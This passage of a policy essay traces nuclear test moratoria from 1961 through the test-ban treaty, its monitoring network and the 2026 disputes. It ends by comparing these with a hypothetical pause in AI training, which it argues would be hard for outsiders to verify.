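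The Soviet promise depended on what the Western powers did, but it did not specify whether France counted, and Moscow used this ambiguity when it suited. The Soviet delegate in Geneva did not mention the fourth French test after it took place, according to The Press' *A-Test by France* (1961). Observers thought Moscow wanted to avoid embarrassing the French Communists, who were backing President de Gaulle in the Algerian crisis. Three weeks later, he threatened that the Soviet Union would resume testing if France or any other Western power tested again, NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Talks* reported. He accused Britain and the United States of benefiting from the French results, which both denied. He had made a similar threat in July 1960 over American plans for underground research explosions, according to New Zealand Press Association's *Bid To Halt Underground Blasts In U.S.*

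On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so two days later. It blamed the West's "threatening attitude" in the dispute over Berlin, according to Realtime1960s' *Soviets to Resume Nuclear Tests, Claim to Have "Super-Bomb"*. The United States answered with an underground test on 15 September. At the end of October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history, which Atomic Archive lists at 58 megatons.

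A week after the Soviet Union resumed testing, the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) set out American intelligence agencies' view of Soviet motives. Soviet commanders wanted new tests, above all for missile defenses. Early in 1961, Soviet leaders had probably expected the Americans to resume first and take the blame. By July or August an American resumption looked unlikely, and the Western governments were standing firm over Berlin, so Moscow probably decided in late July to go ahead. Workers had been preparing the test sites for months in case they were needed.

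The agencies did not mention French tests among the motives. France had given Moscow a grievance and an excuse, but the halt ended when the Soviet Union had more to gain by testing than by waiting. Better detection would not have saved the halt, because Moscow wanted the world to see its bombs. Outside monitoring can deter a government from cheating in secret, but not from breaking a promise in order to frighten people.

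### The halt that began in the 1990s

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed by treaty to test only underground, and they kept testing there for nearly three decades. Mikhail Gorbachev unilaterally stopped Soviet tests in 1985, but the United States did not follow. The Soviet Union gave that as its reason for resuming tests in February 1987, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

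The next attempt worked. These are the countries known to have tested, with the date of the last test that each acknowledges:

| Country | Total tests | Last test |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 715 | 1990 |
| Britain | 45 | 1991 |
| United States | More than 1,000 | 1992 |
| France | 210 | January 1996 |
| China | 45 | July 1996 |
| India | Fewer than 10 | 1998 |
| Pakistan | Fewer than 10 | 1998 |
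| North Korea | 6 | 2017 |

France stopped nuclear testing in 1992, but in June 1995 its new president, Jacques Chirac, announced eight more tests. According to The Moscow Times' *Can French Ride Test Storm?*, diplomats expected him to ride out the protests. France later pledged that the series would be its last and that it would support a ban on all nuclear blasts, according to The Moscow Times' *France Says Nuclear Tests Will Be Last*. It ended the series after six of the eight planned tests.

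China was also still testing, yet neither country's tests led the Americans, Russians or British to resume. When the Soviet Union broke the moratorium in 1961, the United States resumed testing within two weeks. This time France had promised to end its tests, a permanent ban was about a year away, and there was no crisis like Berlin to give the others a reason to test.

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996, after negotiators in Geneva failed to agree unanimously (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). It bans every nuclear explosion but takes effect only when 44 named countries have all ratified it. Nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia. Under international law, a country that has signed a treaty should not defeat its purpose while ratification is pending. Nobody can penalize a nuclear power that breaks this rule, yet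 the major powers have kept to the ban.

### How outsiders detect a test

The treaty's organization, the CTBTO in Vienna, already runs a monitoring network. By February 2026 it had certified 307 of a planned 337 facilities, according to the CTBTO (2026). They use four methods:

- Seismic stations record the shaking that an explosion sends through the ground.
- Hydroacoustic stations listen for sound waves in the oceans.
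- Infrasound stations pick up sound in the air too low for people to hear.
- Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

The network can detect tests with a yield of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's. The CTBTO (2026) reported that the network detected all six North Korean tests.

Smaller tests are harder to detect. A country can also muffle a larger test by exploding the device in a big underground cavity, which is called decoupling. On 30 September 2026 the American nuclear weapons agency set off ordinary explosives underground in Nevada to get better at detecting small tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes how the blast imitated a muffled nuclear test. The treaty would let inspectors visit a suspicious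 site at short notice, but only once it is in force.

### Why the second halt has lasted

The halt has lasted partly because a government can't expect to test a powerful new warhead secretly at full strength. But detection carries no penalty by itself, and the halt began before the monitoring network existed.

The powers that have tested the most also have little to gain from more tests. The United States has plenty of data from more than 1,000 explosions, and it can study its warheads with simulations and laboratory experiments. In Losey's *Experts* (2025), experts agreed that if the Americans resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up. The halt therefore protects the American lead. The countries that have tested since 1996 had all done few or no tests before then, which fits this explanation.

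China fits it less well. It had conducted only 45 tests, so it had much more to learn from testing than the Americans or Russians did, yet it has acknowledged none for thirty years. Stigma may explain part of that. A country that tested today would be almost alone, since 188 countries have signed the treaty, while in 1961 governments were used to seeing dozens of tests a year. Chirac went ahead despite the protests, but he cut his series short and promised never to repeat it. China would also risk giving the Americans a reason to resume, and they could learn from new tests too. The evidence doesn't show how much of China's record is due to stigma and how much to that calculation.

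Some countries have been punished for testing. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in 1998, though it lifted most of them within a few years, and the UN Security Council has sanctioned North Korea since 2006. None of the three had signed the treaty, so the penalties fell on parties that had made no commitment, as they did under the soy moratorium. The countries that had signed avoided penalties by keeping their commitment.

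### The strain since 2023

In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty, saying it wanted to match the United States, which had never ratified. In late October 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, but it was unclear what he meant. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that he gave the order to the Department of War, which doesn't test warheads, and that some people thought he meant missiles. Russia also threatened to resume testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026).

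The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired on 5 February 2026. The next day an American official accused China of secretly testing a bomb on 22 June 2020. Another official later gave the seismic magnitude as about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

The CTBTO first said that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Eleven days later it reported two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, near that place. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, so it could not determine their cause. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published an ambassador's denial, which relied on the CTBTO's first statement. China also urged the United States to renew its commitment to the halt.

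The treaty bans even the smallest explosion, but the network can identify only those above 500 tonnes. Below that level, a country could cheat undetected, and a country that complied could not prove it. Trump's phrase "on an equal basis" works like a loose competitor clause because it lets him respond to what he believes a rival has done. The VCDNP (2026), a Vienna research center, suggested that the nuclear powers consult one another and take steps to build confidence about activity at their old test sites. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reported that in October Washington and Beijing were discussing visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China had raised.

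Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said on 9 October in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that no country was openly violating the treaty and that nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations. Formal support was still growing. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported in September that a 179th country had ratified the treaty and that Moscow blamed Washington for the treaty not being in force.

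### How norms disappear

The political scientists Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn asked in 2012 why international norms sometimes vanish. According to *Why norms rarely die*, the norms they judged dead or dying included those against hiring mercenaries and against unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sink merchant ships without warning.

The norm against mercenaries eroded over decades, while the submarine norm collapsed almost at once. The legal definition of a mercenary is so narrow that hardly anyone meets it, and governments hired more and more private military companies with few consequences. By 1936 the main naval powers had agreed that a submarine must get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. Germany abandoned the rule soon after war broke out in 1939, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the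 attack on Pearl Harbor.

A vague norm can apparently weaken in ordinary times, because each breach is arguable and none provokes a strong response. A precise norm leaves less room for argument, but a crisis can break it quickly, since everybody sees the first breach and has a reason to respond. This is how the first testing halt ended. The rule was simple, but the Berlin crisis changed what the Soviet Union stood to gain from testing, and the United States resumed its own tests within two weeks of the Soviet Union.

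The present strain on the norm looks more like slow erosion. The rule is precise on paper, but nobody can apply it to very small explosions. If the major powers began conducting these and using one another's tests as an excuse, the norm might shrink to a ban on large tests. *Why norms rarely die* argues that norms usually survive in some form, though compliance rises and falls and governments add exceptions. A full-sized American test would be more dangerous, and Kimball expects it would set off a chain reaction of tests by other countries.

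Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, found that governments tend to challenge a norm by disobeying it when it is not part of an international negotiating system. The Soviet Union broke the testing halt in 1961 during talks in Geneva, but those talks concerned a future treaty and had produced no rules for handling disputes. Today's treaty has an organization to which both accuser and accused can appeal, which may be one reason the dispute over 2020 has not escalated so far.

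### Why an AI pause would be harder to check

A nuclear test shakes the ground thousands of kilometers away, but training an AI model leaves no comparable signal. Satellites can photograph a large data center, and its electricity use may show that it is busy, but the same chips could be training a new model or answering customers' questions. To tell the difference, an outsider would usually need access to the building, the chips or the company's records. The test-ban treaty provides for inspections of that kind, but its members still can't use them after thirty years.

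Several AI companies said in 2026 that they might stop training if their rivals did. If they all stopped, each would be in the position governments are in with nuclear tests below 500 tonnes. It could suspect the others of continuing but have no proof, and a company that had stopped would struggle to prove that.

The companies also have more to gain from carrying on. The United States can forgo its next test because it learned most of what it needs from the previous thousand, whereas an AI company expects its next model to be much better than its last. In that respect the companies are closer to the Soviet commanders of 1961. Governments could also keep improving their weapons during a halt, without explosions. Eisenhower promised to continue weapons research even as he let the first halt lapse. A company that paused only the release of new models could likewise keep improving them in private,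 which makes such a pause easier to accept but less useful against dangers that arise during training.
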